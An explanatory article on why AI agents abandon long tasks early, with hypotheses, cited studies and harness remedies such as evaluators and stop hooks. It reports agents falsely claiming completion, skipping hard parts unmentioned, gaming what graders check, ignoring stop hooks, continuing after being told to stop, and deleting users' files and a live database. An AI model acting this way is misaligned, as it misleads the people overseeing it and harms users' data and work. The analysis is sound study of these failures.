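In April 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which describes what its researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw over months of running Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long jobs without supervision. Opus 4.5 regularly left parts of large, loosely specified tasks undone and then said it had finished. In one project, Greenblatt told it to be thorough in reproducing a published experiment and trying some variations, but it often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report. It tended to skip the harder parts, or those where a user couldn't easily see whether the work was complete.

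Misunderstanding can't explain all of these stops. Greenblatt gave some agents specific conditions for stopping. The agents checked, found that they had not met the conditions, and stopped anyway with a poor excuse. They did this after a stretch without progress, but made more progress when he had them continue. When he asked an agent whether it had completed its full instructions, it typically answered right away that it hadn't.

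Greenblatt doesn't say how often this happened. He uses agents on unusually difficult work that is hard to check, which he thinks makes the problem more common. He has suggested several causes, and others have added more. Several could be true at once.

### Penalties on length and cost

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Because long attempts are expensive, developers may subtract points for length, time or cost. Greenblatt suspects that such penalties have given models a general drive to finish, which can override a user's instructions.

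*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) shows what a penalty can look like. A correct answer of length L receives this adjustment:

adjustment = clip((14,000 − L) / 2,000 − 1, −1, 0)

L is measured in tokens, and "clip" keeps the result between −1 and 0. An answer of up to 12,000 tokens loses no points, one of 13,000 loses half a point, and one of 14,000 or more loses a full point.

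With a similar penalty, an agent would learn to stop when the penalty for more work exceeds the likely gain. Suppose another hour would raise the chance of passing from 80% to 84%, a gain of 0.04 points, but would add a penalty of 0.05. Training would favour stopping, although many users would want the extra hour. Greenblatt expects this mismatch to be worst on long, open-ended jobs, because a grader may miss the extra progress while the penalty still applies.

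Training a model with a length limit can also make it stop well short of that limit. In *DLER* (2025), answers settled at about 2,000 tokens under a 4,000-token limit because the model had learned mainly from easy problems it could already solve briefly. After the researchers filtered out problems that were too easy or too hard, answers first became shorter and then grew to the full limit. These were reasoning problems, so the result may not carry over to agents, but it suggests that the choice of training tasks matters as much as the length penalty.

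The effect of a length penalty also depends on what it counts. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) describes training coding agents with a penalty on any single response longer than about 2,000 tokens. An agent could avoid this penalty by working in many short turns, so the penalty gives it little direct reason to abandon a long task. The training also penalises tool errors, which is a more plausible reason to stop early, since every further call risks another error.

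Two people Nolan interviewed also blame cost. Yoshua Bengio says that companies train models to use little computing power "for obvious economic reasons", and that this can conflict with what users ask for. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, says that models learned to write long answers because human graders thought they looked more thorough. Long answers cost more, so developers then trained models to be concise, and he says a model that learns this too well does less than the user asked. Neither offers measurements, and a model that writes short answers won't necessarily stop a long task early.

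### Training that ended when the context window filled

Greenblatt's second suggestion is that many training harnesses had no compaction, so a run failed when the context window was full. An agent that wrapped up in time would have scored better than one that ran out of context. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, similarly gives −0.5 to any attempt that hits the token limit, however good the work was, and sends only attempts that end before the limit to the grader.

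If this is the cause, stops should cluster near the end of the window and move when the apparent window is larger. Opus 4.5 often finished just before its 200,000-token window filled, and Sonnet 4.5 stopped rushing when Cognition gave it a larger apparent window. Opus 4.6 fits this explanation less well, because it had a 1-million-token window but tended to stop early at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, though less severely. GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned its 81-page documentation job before the harness had compacted anything. Greenblatt suggests that a habit learned with shorter windows might persist in longer ones, but this makes the explanation harder to disprove.

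Stopping before compaction could be sensible, because a bad summary of the earlier work can ruin the rest of the job. Greenblatt objects that the agent should then give that reason instead of saying that the work is done.

Models may also stop early because they have had too little practice with the later stages of long tasks. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained four copies to imitate the same 59,407 recorded sessions by a stronger model, but cut the sessions off at a different point for each copy. Each copy then attempted every task in a set of command-line tasks eight times.

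| Training cutoff (tokens) | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 24 | 78 |
| About 8,000 | 25 | 97 |
| About 12,000 | 29 | 111 |
| About 16,000 | 26 | 110 |

The copy with the shortest cutoff tended to give up after an error. In a task to collect data from a website, it never recovered after seeing the bug, and sometimes treated the faulty output as acceptable. One password-cracking task took about 30 steps, and only the copies with the two longest cutoffs solved it. But the longest cutoff made agents continue too long. Some wrote a working program, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting problem.

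This experiment suggests that the length of training examples can change persistence even without a length penalty. But a longer cutoff also gives the model more text to learn from, so the copies may also differ in skill. The pattern has exceptions, such as a text-editing task where the copy with the shortest cutoff had the longest runs, averaging 28 steps.

### One wrong stop ends the run

An agent on a long job has many chances to decide that it has finished. If it continues when it should stop, it wastes some effort but can stop at the next chance. Stopping too early ends the run, so an agent that made both mistakes equally often would still abandon many long jobs.

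Suppose a model has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping at each decision, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through 200 decisions is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The table shows how this chance changes with the error rate and the length of the job.

| Chance of a wrong stop at each decision | Survives 50 decisions | Survives 200 | Survives 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 13% | 0.004% |
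| 0.5% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

The calculation is similar to the one for errors in single steps. The difference is that an agent can often fix a bad edit, but once it stops, it can't continue unless someone restarts it.

*BAGEN* (2026) measures a similar effect. At each turn, the model estimated whether it could still finish within its budget, and the harness ended the run the first time the estimate was that it could not. This rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens that agents would have used on failed runs, but lowered their overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens and had the highest rate of "false aborts" (6.6%), which are runs that ended early but would have succeeded.

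Greenblatt doubts that this is the main cause. He told agents to be very thorough, and they still stopped early. He also argues that if their decisions were merely unreliable, some agents would be absurdly thorough, and he hasn't seen this.

Other people have seen models do unnecessary work, which weakens Greenblatt's second argument. Anthropic's staff complained that Opus 5 kept rechecking finished work. In *why do models task game*, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro often kept trying to speed up a program after being told in a message that the project was cancelled and needed no further work. Gemini sometimes continued even when told to end the session immediately. When one user told a chatbot based on Opus 4.6 that he was busy and leaving, it took this as permission to start a job it had proposed. Greenblatt also acknowledges that unnecessary work is easier to overlook than an unfinished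 task.

The timing of stops is better evidence against a purely random error, since agents on AutoLab and FrontierSWE tended to stop just after submitting work. *Long-Horizon Scaling* compared runs of the same model on the same task and, after accounting for this tendency, found that the time since an agent's last improvement had no detectable effect on whether it stopped. Random errors could still play a part if agents decide whether to stop mainly when they submit work, but then a run has far fewer than 200 such decisions.

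SkillHorizon's results are also hard to reconcile with a constant risk of stopping. Gemini 3.8 Flash typically gave up on the longest tasks after using about 4% of its allowance. The shortest tasks are about 6% as long as the longest, so a constant risk per tool call should have made it abandon many of those too, but the benchmark recorded no such cases. Gemini may have given up because of the size of the whole task.

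### False success in shared notes

Some harnesses divide a project among several agents, which leave notes for one another. Greenblatt has seen an agent finish its own part and write that the whole project is complete. Later agents believe the note, sometimes despite evidence to the contrary. Redwood Research reports that write-ups also occasionally convinced AI reviewers that an agent had succeeded, even when the reviewers had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating it had used.

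Greenblatt can't explain why the opposite error, a false note that much work remains, doesn't spread as easily and keep all the other agents working. One possible reason is that an agent that believes such a note will look for the remaining work and may discover the mistake, while an agent that believes the project is complete has no reason to look.

Shared notes can't be the original cause, because some agent has to write the first false note. They also can't explain why a single agent would stop early when it can see its whole history, as GPT-5.6 Sol did after 11 pages.

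### Training against endless loops

Agents sometimes repeat the same failed action many times, so developers have a reason to penalise repetition. Greenblatt suggests that a model could learn from such penalties to avoid anything that resembles being stuck. It might then abandon a job that is merely repetitive, such as converting 40 similar files, or one on which progress has slowed.

*Long-MDR* (2026) penalises research agents for stalled reasoning and repeated searches, and also for unsuccessful runs that stop after very few tool calls. Its developers evidently saw that agents could either continue unproductively or give up too soon. Agents penalised only for stalled reasoning and repeated searches might learn to quit early.

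This explanation fits Greenblatt's observation that agents often stop after a stretch without progress, and SkillHorizon's long tasks are repetitive. But in AutoLab and FrontierSWE, agents that had recently improved their score were more likely to stop than agents that had been stuck for longer, apparently because the recent improvements came with a submission.

### Graders that check only part of a task

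A training grader rarely checks everything a task requires. If it opens five of the 40 code files at random, an agent that skipped five files would go undetected about 49% of the time. If training also penalized length, that agent might score better on average than one that converted every file. One reader of Greenblatt's observations replied that he had heard such partial checks are common in reinforcement learning.

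Greenblatt has a similar explanation for why agents skip the difficult parts. If a grader can easily see a failed attempt but not a missing one, training rewards the agent for leaving out the risky part and not mentioning it. This would explain false completion reports as well as early stopping, whereas a length penalty alone gives an agent no reason to hide what it left undone.

### Guessing what the grader will check

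Yuqian Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes something similar from his work training and evaluating agents. The agent reasons privately about which tests the evaluation will probably run. It then writes a couple of easy tests, makes its program pass them, and declares the job done. Fu gives an extreme example from research at Google DeepMind. An agent tests only whether its function returns an empty list when given an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list.

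Fu describes an agent that considers a task finished once its work meets its guess about what will be checked. He distinguishes this from reward hacking because the agent doesn't alter the tests or exploit a flaw in them. He says the problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable.

To explain the underlying cause, Fu cites research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward hacking, by contrast, is a kind of behaviour, which a model could learn as a simple habit without thinking about a grader.

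They measured reward seeking in intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed only at capability, with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then needed that tool to complete the task.

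A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's behaviour depended much more on its beliefs about the grader.

This supports Fu's general idea but not every part of his account. Højmark and colleagues measured honesty and coding style, and didn't test whether models stop early. In the promise test, reward seeking made the model do more to complete the task, so reward seeking could increase or reduce the work a model does, depending on what the model predicts the grader will reward. The evidence that reward seeking grew during training was mixed on one set of ordinary programming exercises for agents. The study also compared earlier and later stages of one training run, which provides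 little evidence about whether larger models are worse.

Another finding that Fu cites fits his account poorly. In an OpenAI study, how often a model mentioned that it might be in a test rose during training from 2% to 20.6% of cases on alignment tests, but stayed at zero on capability tests, which long coding jobs seem to resemble more. A model could still be thinking about a grader without saying so. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of this in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Opus 4.8, including some where the model wrote nothing about grading.

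The most direct support for Fu comes from *why do models task game*. In one experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro was asked to install a check that would examine every file in a program for a certain type of error before changes were saved. The program already had 258 such errors, which the model had to fix to pass its own check. In 69 of 100 runs it didn't fix them, usually because it had made the check cover only the files it was changing. It took such shortcuts less often when told that a grader would review the check. The improvement was smaller with a simple pattern-matching script as the grader than with a senior engineer, and the model often guessed which command the script would look for.

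In another experiment, the agent had to speed up a chart without changing its appearance. In one run, the agent noticed that the automatic test was switched off and then falsely reported success. The researchers restarted this run many times from just before the decision. Telling the agent that the test was back on eliminated the false reports, while telling it that the test was still off had little effect. The agent never mentioned that it might be in an evaluation, so a model can respond to weak checking without thinking that the whole task is an evaluation. Both experiments concern false completion rather than stopping early, and the second rests on a kind of run that occurred in only 2 of 77 attempts.

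### Endings learned from ordinary text

Models learn from human writing before reinforcement learning. A reader of Greenblatt's observations suggested that models pick up the habit of bringing a story to a close from this writing. Once an agent reaches a milestone, the most natural continuation may be to wrap up.

The AutoLab logs are consistent with this. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, 86.7% of the runs that agents ended themselves finished with a claim of completion, and only 3.4% of the final messages mentioned time. But an agent trained with rewards for handing in work might behave the same way.

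An article published by O'Reilly describes an agent that seemed strongly inclined to close open items. A software developer told Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agents, that every outstanding fix had to go into the current release. Over about six weeks, it proposed more than a dozen times to move work to a later release that did not exist. In one message, it quoted the rule correctly and also recommended breaking it. Wendi Soto, a cybersecurity researcher, suggested that the imaginary release was a place to put unfinished items "so they stop counting as open".

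The developer's own theory describes almost the opposite of early stopping. He thinks the agent always tries to have a next action waiting. His evidence is that it ended nearly every message by proposing one. Two people read the same logs very differently, which shows how little behaviour alone can establish about its cause. The agent attributed its behaviour to "velocity pressure", but the article warns that a model can check what it wrote but not why. The reasons an agent gives for stopping are therefore poor evidence of the real cause.

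### Broader reasons for failing long tasks

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, written by someone who has worked with METR's tests, covers failure in general. Long tasks may require more judgement or more specialised knowledge. They give an agent more chances to make random mistakes. They may differ from anything in its training, and the agent may start to imitate its own earlier errors. They also require the agent to manage time and resources.

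Most of the proposed explanations would make an agent's work worse without making it stop. The author thinks random mistakes are definitely part of the explanation for failure, but notes that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, which wouldn't happen if the risk were constant. The rate possibly falls because agents fail the hardest tasks early, so the longer runs are mostly on easier tasks.

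Poor time management is the hypothesis most relevant to early stopping. Agents checked the clock in only 10.1% of AutoLab runs, so most had little information about how much time was left. *Long-Horizon Scaling* compares runs that ended early with runs of the same model that had a similar score at that point but kept working. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE, so the agents that stopped were often giving up improvements they could have made. However, an agent that doesn't track time should also work too long on hopeless approaches, and *Long-Horizon Scaling* says that models often do.

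### Differences between generations

A developer can change the length penalty, the training harness, the graders and the mix of tasks for every new model, and any of these changes could make one generation more persistent than the next. If stopping errors are random, a small drop in the error rate could also make a large difference over a long task. If a new model's chance of wrongly stopping at each decision fell from 1% to 0.5%, its chance of getting through 200 decisions without wrongly stopping would rise from 13% to 37%.

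Endings learned from text are less likely to explain a difference between successive models, because those models are trained on much of the same writing. Shared notes depend mainly on the harness, though a new model might be less likely to treat them as true.

In Greenblatt's experience, Opus 4.6 stopped later and less severely than Opus 4.5, but its context window was also five times as large. He can't tell how much of the improvement came from the window and how much from other changes in training. In April, he gave about a 70% chance that problems like these would be greatly reduced within a year, and he was more confident about early stopping than about exaggerated reports. Users still complained about early stopping or incomplete work in the three Anthropic models released from May to July.

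The AutoLab results suggest that persistence isn't a fixed trait of one company's models. Cursor found GPT-5.2 more persistent than Opus 4.5, but on AutoLab the later GPT-5.5 ended 97% of its runs itself, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7, and typically used about a third as much of the time budget. The tasks and harnesses differ, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic's models have overtaken OpenAI's in persistence.

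GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the least over the whole AutoLab budget but the most per hour of work. Training models to save time might produce this pattern. Stopping early also raises an agent's hourly rate, because gains come fastest at the start, but the two models still ranked first and third when *Long-Horizon Scaling* compared all seven models over the same early period. They may simply work faster and reach a plausible stopping point sooner.

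### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The clearest test of the length-penalty explanation would be to train copies of one model with the same tasks, graders, context window and amount of training, varying only the size of the penalty. Researchers could then give each copy the 40-file job, allow far more tool calls than the job needs, and count how often it stops with files left. They should first check that every copy can convert a single file, because the penalty might make a model less skilled, which could look like a loss of persistence. Training results vary by chance, so they would need to train several copies at each penalty size.

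*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* already includes training runs without some of its penalties but with the same tools and pass-or-fail reward. Counting how often the model stops before finishing in runs like these would take little extra work, although a penalty on each response is a weaker test than a penalty on the whole job.

Similar experiments could test the other explanations:

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if it is right |
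|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | The size of the penalty on the whole job | A larger penalty causes more early stops, even far from the context limit |
| Full context window ended training runs | Whether the training harness ends the run or compacts the conversation | With compaction, fewer stops near the context limit |
| Wrong stops at random | The number of chances to stop, with the work unchanged | More chances cause more early stops |
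| False success in notes | Whether later agents can read earlier status reports | Without the reports, fewer early stops in shared projects only |
| Training against loops | The penalty for repeated actions | A smaller penalty causes fewer stops on repetitive jobs |
| Partial grading | The share of the work that the training grader checks | Fuller checks cause agents to skip less |
| Endings learned from text | The stage of training at which researchers test the model | Early stops appear before reinforcement learning |

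Fu's explanation needs a different experiment because it concerns what the model believes about the grader. Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method by training one copy of a model on documents in which graders open only the first ten files of a job, and another on documents in which they open every file. If both copies received the same 40 files and the first stopped much sooner, its belief about the grader would be the likely reason.

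## Ways to keep agents working, and the risk of going too far

Users can't retrain a model that stops early, but they can have something other than the working model decide when the job ends. Cursor used a judge agent for this, while Cognition changed how large the context window appeared to the model. Together, two articles by Anthropic's engineers describe a fuller approach that uses a written list of requirements, a separate agent that checks the work, and restarts with an empty context window. Users of Claude Code can add a stop hook to block early exits.

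### How the harness takes over the decision

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes two faults that appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 worked over several sessions from a short prompt such as "build a clone of claude.ai". The agent tried to build everything at once and often ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, the agent would start a new session, see that much of the program existed, and declare the job done.

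The remedy starts before any coding, with an opening session that expands the brief into a written list of features. For the claude.ai clone, this list had over 200 entries, such as a button that opens a new conversation. Each entry included steps for testing it and was initially marked "failing". A later agent that finds 150 failing entries has little reason to think the project is complete. To convert 40 code files, the list would have 40 entries, each requiring that the file use the new date function, pass tests and keep its comments unchanged.

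If the working agent decides for itself when an entry passes, it could open 11 files and mark all 80 as examined. Anthropic's second article, from March 2026, reports that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a person can see it is mediocre. The harness in that article therefore has a separate agent, the evaluator, which clicks through the running program as a user would. Before each stage, the two agents agree in writing on what counts as done. One stage, which included a level editor for a video game, had 27 criteria.

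A separate evaluator can still be too lenient. In early runs, it found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer who built the harness read the evaluator's logs for decisions he disagreed with and revised its prompt. After several rounds of this, the evaluator still missed bugs in less prominent features, but he found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

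A user could add a stop hook to such a harness to enforce the evaluator's decision. When the agent tried to finish, the hook would read the list and send back the failing entries as the next instruction. Claude Code's built-in /goal command works similarly. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that the user types a condition, and a small, fast model checks whether it has been met each time the agent tries to hand back control. The model can answer that the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible to meet. If it is not yet met, the agent continues.

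This second model reads only the conversation and can't open files or run tests. "All 40 files are converted" would be a poor condition because the agent could claim it without having done the work. A better condition specifies a search command that must find no uses of the old function, requires the tests to pass, and forbids changes to the test files. The user can also add a limit, such as stopping after 20 turns. Anthropic says these checks usually cost very little compared with the agent's own work, but gives no figures for how many more jobs agents finish with them.

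In a restart, the harness ends the session and opens a new one with an empty context window. The new agent reads a progress file and the history of saved changes, picks one failing entry, and leaves the code working for the next agent. Unlike compaction, a restart carries over none of the conversation, so the new agent knows only what the notes and the code contain. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a partial solution that stores the complete log outside the context window, so the harness can retrieve passages that a summary left out.

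Even an unreliable evaluator could make a large difference. In the earlier calculation, a model with a 1% chance of wrongly stopping at each of 200 decisions had a 13% chance of getting through them all. If an evaluator caught four out of five wrong stops, the risk would fall to 0.2% per decision, and the chance of getting through all 200 would rise to 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67%. This assumes the evaluator's mistakes are independent. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the working model, it may approve the same wrong stop every time.

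### Supports that newer models no longer needed

According to the March article, Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed the restarts because it rushed so much as its context window filled that compaction alone wasn't enough. This habit had largely disappeared in Opus 4.5, so the engineer dropped the restarts and ran each project as one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes slightly further, describing the habit as gone and the restarts as "dead weight".

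Neither article counts early stops, and Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 stop just before its context window filled. His jobs were unusually hard to check, which may explain the disagreement, but the disagreement is still a reason to test a harness without restarts before relying on it. The November article also describes Opus 4.5 declaring projects finished because it saw completed features. This can happen even when the window is nearly empty, so a new model can lose one habit that causes early stopping and keep another.

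When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer stopped dividing the work into stages. The new model then worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program. He kept the planner, which expands the user's prompt into a specification, because without it the agent built a program with fewer features. He also kept the evaluator but moved it to the end of the build, since the parts that Opus 4.6 could handle reliably no longer needed checking.

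The evaluator still found shortcuts in the music program that a screenshot wouldn't have revealed. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the specification required it. After a round of repairs, the record button switched on and off but didn't capture any sound.

These runs aren't a controlled comparison of the two models, because Opus 4.5 built a tool for making video games, Opus 4.6 built a music program, and the harness changed too. The engineer's method of simplifying the harness is a more useful guide. He first cut many parts at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he began removing one at a time.

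With Opus 4.5, the full harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent with the same one-sentence prompt. The single agent's game didn't respond to the player, whereas the engineer could play the harness's game, although he got stuck behind a wall. Some of the extra money paid for a larger program, because the planner had turned the prompt into 16 features. The music program took about four hours and $124. The article describes individual runs, so it can't show how often the harness prevents an unfinished job.

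Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, from September 2025, reports that a related remedy, automatically deleting old tool results, improved performance by 29% on an internal test of complex searches, and by 39% when the agent could also save notes to files. In another test, with 100 turns of web searching, deleting old results reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have overflowed the context window. Anthropic doesn't say whether agents also gave up less often, which is a separate problem from running out of context.

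### The dispute over Opus 4.7 and stop hooks

A stop hook is useful only if it works and the model acts on its message. In *Tell HN*, a Hacker News post from 24 April 2026, LatencyKills complained that Opus 4.7 routinely ignored a stop hook that had worked perfectly with earlier models. The hook was meant to stop the agent finishing if it had changed the code without running the tests afterwards. When LatencyKills asked why it kept ignoring the hook, the agent apologised and promised to obey, then ignored it again a few turns later.

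The script itself may have been faulty. One commenter pointed out that its output was not valid JSON, the data format in which Claude Code reads a hook's decision. The version in the post has line breaks inside a quoted string, which JSON doesn't allow. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, if a hook's output is invalid JSON, the agent may stop as if nothing had blocked it. Another commenter blamed the script's exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. That objection is weaker, because the documentation allows that code as long as the JSON is valid.

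But LatencyKills may have added the line breaks to make the post readable. A broken script also wouldn't explain why the hook had worked before, unless Claude Code had changed too, as one commenter suspected.

Another possibility is that the hook worked but the model ignored its message. A stop hook can keep the loop going and give the model a reason, but it can't make the model run the tests. In one reply, the agent wrote that it had "defended my prior work" instead of following the hook. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one suggests that the model received the hook's message. A commenter guessed that Anthropic trains Claude to distrust commands in tool results, since attackers can hide instructions there, and that the model treated the hook's message the same way.

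Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, apologised and asked LatencyKills to submit an affected session so the team could investigate. The discussion doesn't include a diagnosis. At least one other user said that Opus 4.7 paid less attention to hooks than Opus 4.6, but nobody counted how often either model failed to follow one.

Stop hooks also have weaknesses that don't depend on the model. Claude Code users can set many other hooks to block an action if the hook crashes, but this setting has no effect on stop hooks, so a crash lets the agent stop. To prevent endless loops, the sample script in Anthropic's hooks guide lets the agent stop if the hook has already made it continue, so an agent that tries to stop twice in a row could leave its work unfinished. Testing a stop hook on a job with a known fault and logging when it runs can help reveal these problems.

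### OpenAI's advice for long tasks in Codex

OpenAI also recommends written records. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) of OpenAI describes asking GPT-5.3-Codex to build a design program from an empty folder. Choi gave the agent four text files. One set the specification and defined "done". Another divided the work into milestones, each with commands to verify it, and included an instruction to repair any failure before moving on. The other two held working instructions and a running record of progress and decisions.

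The agent worked for about 25 hours at a very high effort setting, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. Choi says the result was testable but not ready for real use, and credits the files with preventing drift. There was no second run without the files, so it's impossible to tell from this experiment how much they helped or whether the model would have kept going anyway.

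Codex has its own /goal command. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends giving it one objective with one verifiable end, and advises against using it for a list of unrelated tasks. It also recommends specifying what the agent must not change and what should make it pause. Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has met the condition, which suggests that the model doing the work also decides when the work is finished. Claude Code uses a second model to make that decision. OpenAI gives no completion rates for the command.

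OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, whose standard prompt began with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, advises developers not to ask for an upfront plan or for status updates during the work, because these can make the model stop abruptly. Writing progress notes to a file doesn't carry the same risk, because it is a tool call.

In more general guidance on prompts, OpenAI suggests telling the model to take the next step itself if the user has authorised it, rather than ending its turn with a plan, a proposed next step or a routine question. This is safer than a plain order to keep going, but the agent may still misjudge what the user has authorised.

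### When the agent should have stopped

A developer of AI weather forecasts described this kind of misjudgement in Opus 4.6. He asked for a script to run a forecasting model and said he would run it himself on another machine. The agent replied that it would check whether a processor was free, then write the script and launch it. He was also the user whose chatbot took "bye for now I'm busy" as permission to start a job. He admits his wording was ambiguous both times. He suspects AI developers had trained models to keep acting because earlier agents gave up too easily.

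GPT-5.6 did more damage. In July 2026, Nolan reported that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on the investor Matt Shumer's Mac. The agent had been working for over an hour before Shumer stopped it. He had given it fewer safety restrictions than normal, so the harness was part of the cause. A developer, Bruno Lemos, said that the model wiped his company's live database, and the agent later wrote that it had run tests that deleted the data. OpenAI acknowledged the problems and said it was working on them.

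GPT-5.6 Sol also abandoned an 81-page documentation job after 11 pages. The same model can stop too soon on one task and go too far on another, so a single score for persistence would describe it badly.

GPT-5.6 Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, appears to be more careful. OpenAI reports that it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal Codex tasks. OpenAI also found it better at staying within what the user had authorised. A simulation by the developer is limited evidence of how the model behaves on customers' computers, and fewer flags don't show whether it finishes more or less of its work.

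The benchmark *AgentAbstain* (July 2026) tests for both errors with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version where the agent should act and one where it should hold back. A model gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts would score zero, as would one that never acts.

On average, the 17 models got 45.7% of the pairs right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and the much older GPT-4o scored lowest at 33.0%. Models were on average 21 percentage points more accurate on tasks that called for action than on tasks that called for restraint. All 17 models succeeded on 36% of the action tasks but only 9% of the restraint tasks. Models that were better at completing tasks were not meaningfully better at recognising when to stop.

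Models were also no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to look up information. Wrongly deleting a file may do permanent harm, whereas a mistaken search only wastes a little time, so deletion calls for more caution. Users can't assume that an agent will hesitate when the stakes are high, so they have to set its permissions accordingly.

A harness that blocks early exits should therefore still allow justified ones. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could ask for human help. Similarly, the "impossible" verdict in Claude Code's /goal command ends the run and records the goal as failed. Stop hooks that prompt a model for a single judgement also have this option. Anthropic's experimental hooks, which open files and run tests, lack it, although they can better detect that a task is impossible.

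### A worked example of the two costs

Suppose a company gives two agents 1,000 jobs each. The persistent agent leaves 50 unfinished and takes an unwanted action, such as deleting data, in 10. The cautious agent leaves 250 unfinished and takes an unwanted action in 2. All these numbers are invented. The total cost is:

cost = (unfinished jobs × cost of each) + (unwanted actions × cost of each)

If a person can finish an abandoned job for $30 and an unwanted action costs $2,000 to repair, the persistent agent costs the company 50 × $30 + 10 × $2,000 = $21,500. The cautious agent costs 250 × $30 + 2 × $2,000 = $11,500. The persistent agent costs nearly twice as much, but a benchmark that counted only finished jobs would rank it first, because it finishes 95% of them and the cautious agent finishes 75%.

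The table shows how the result changes if the agents work on a copy of the data, so that an unwanted action costs only $200. In the last row, the persistent agent also reports all its unfinished jobs as complete, and each one costs $300 to find and fix.

| Situation | Persistent agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Live data | $21,500 | $11,500 |
| A copy of the data | $3,500 | $7,900 |
| A copy, with false completion reports from the persistent agent | $17,000 | $7,900 |

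If the agents' reports are honest, the two agents cost the same when an unwanted action costs $750, which is 25 times the cost of an unfinished job. Below that, the persistent agent costs the company less. Backups and restricted permissions can therefore change which model is the better choice, even if neither model behaves differently. A check that exposes false reports can also change the choice, because it makes unfinished work cheaper to repair.

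### What to record when comparing two models

To compare how persistent two models are, a user should run both in the same harness. To choose between them as products, the user should run each in the harness its developer recommends. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better in Codex than in SkillHorizon's harness, so it is worth doing both comparisons if time allows.

Both models should start from identical copies of real tasks and attempt each one several times. They should run during the same week, because a product update can change an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same. Some tasks should contain a genuine reason to stop, such as contradictory instructions or a missing permission, because otherwise the comparison will favour a model that never stops.

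| What to record | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|
| Model version, harness version, date and effort setting | Whether something other than the model changed |
| Prompts, tools, permissions and limits | Whether both models had the same chance to finish |
| How each run ended and how much allowance remained | Whether the agent chose to stop or ran out |
| Share of the work done, according to an independent check | Whether the agent stopped with work left or made mistakes |
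| Closing message and list of tool calls | Whether the agent reported its work truthfully |
| Compliance with one early instruction at several points | Whether the agent drifted or disobeyed from the start |
| Hook blocks, compactions and reminders from the user | How much of the persistence came from outside the model |
| Actions beyond the request, including blocked attempts | Whether the agent went too far |
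| Price, running time and minutes of human repair | What each kind of failure costs |

The grader should not know which model produced the work. For the cost calculation, the user should count each kind of failure separately rather than combine them into one success rate.

Rare accidents are the hardest to measure. The persistent agent in the example takes an unwanted action in 1% of jobs, so a trial of 50 jobs has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of showing none. After 50 jobs without an accident, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%. Recording blocked attempts can reveal the risk earlier, because an agent with restricted permissions may try to delete files many times before it succeeds.
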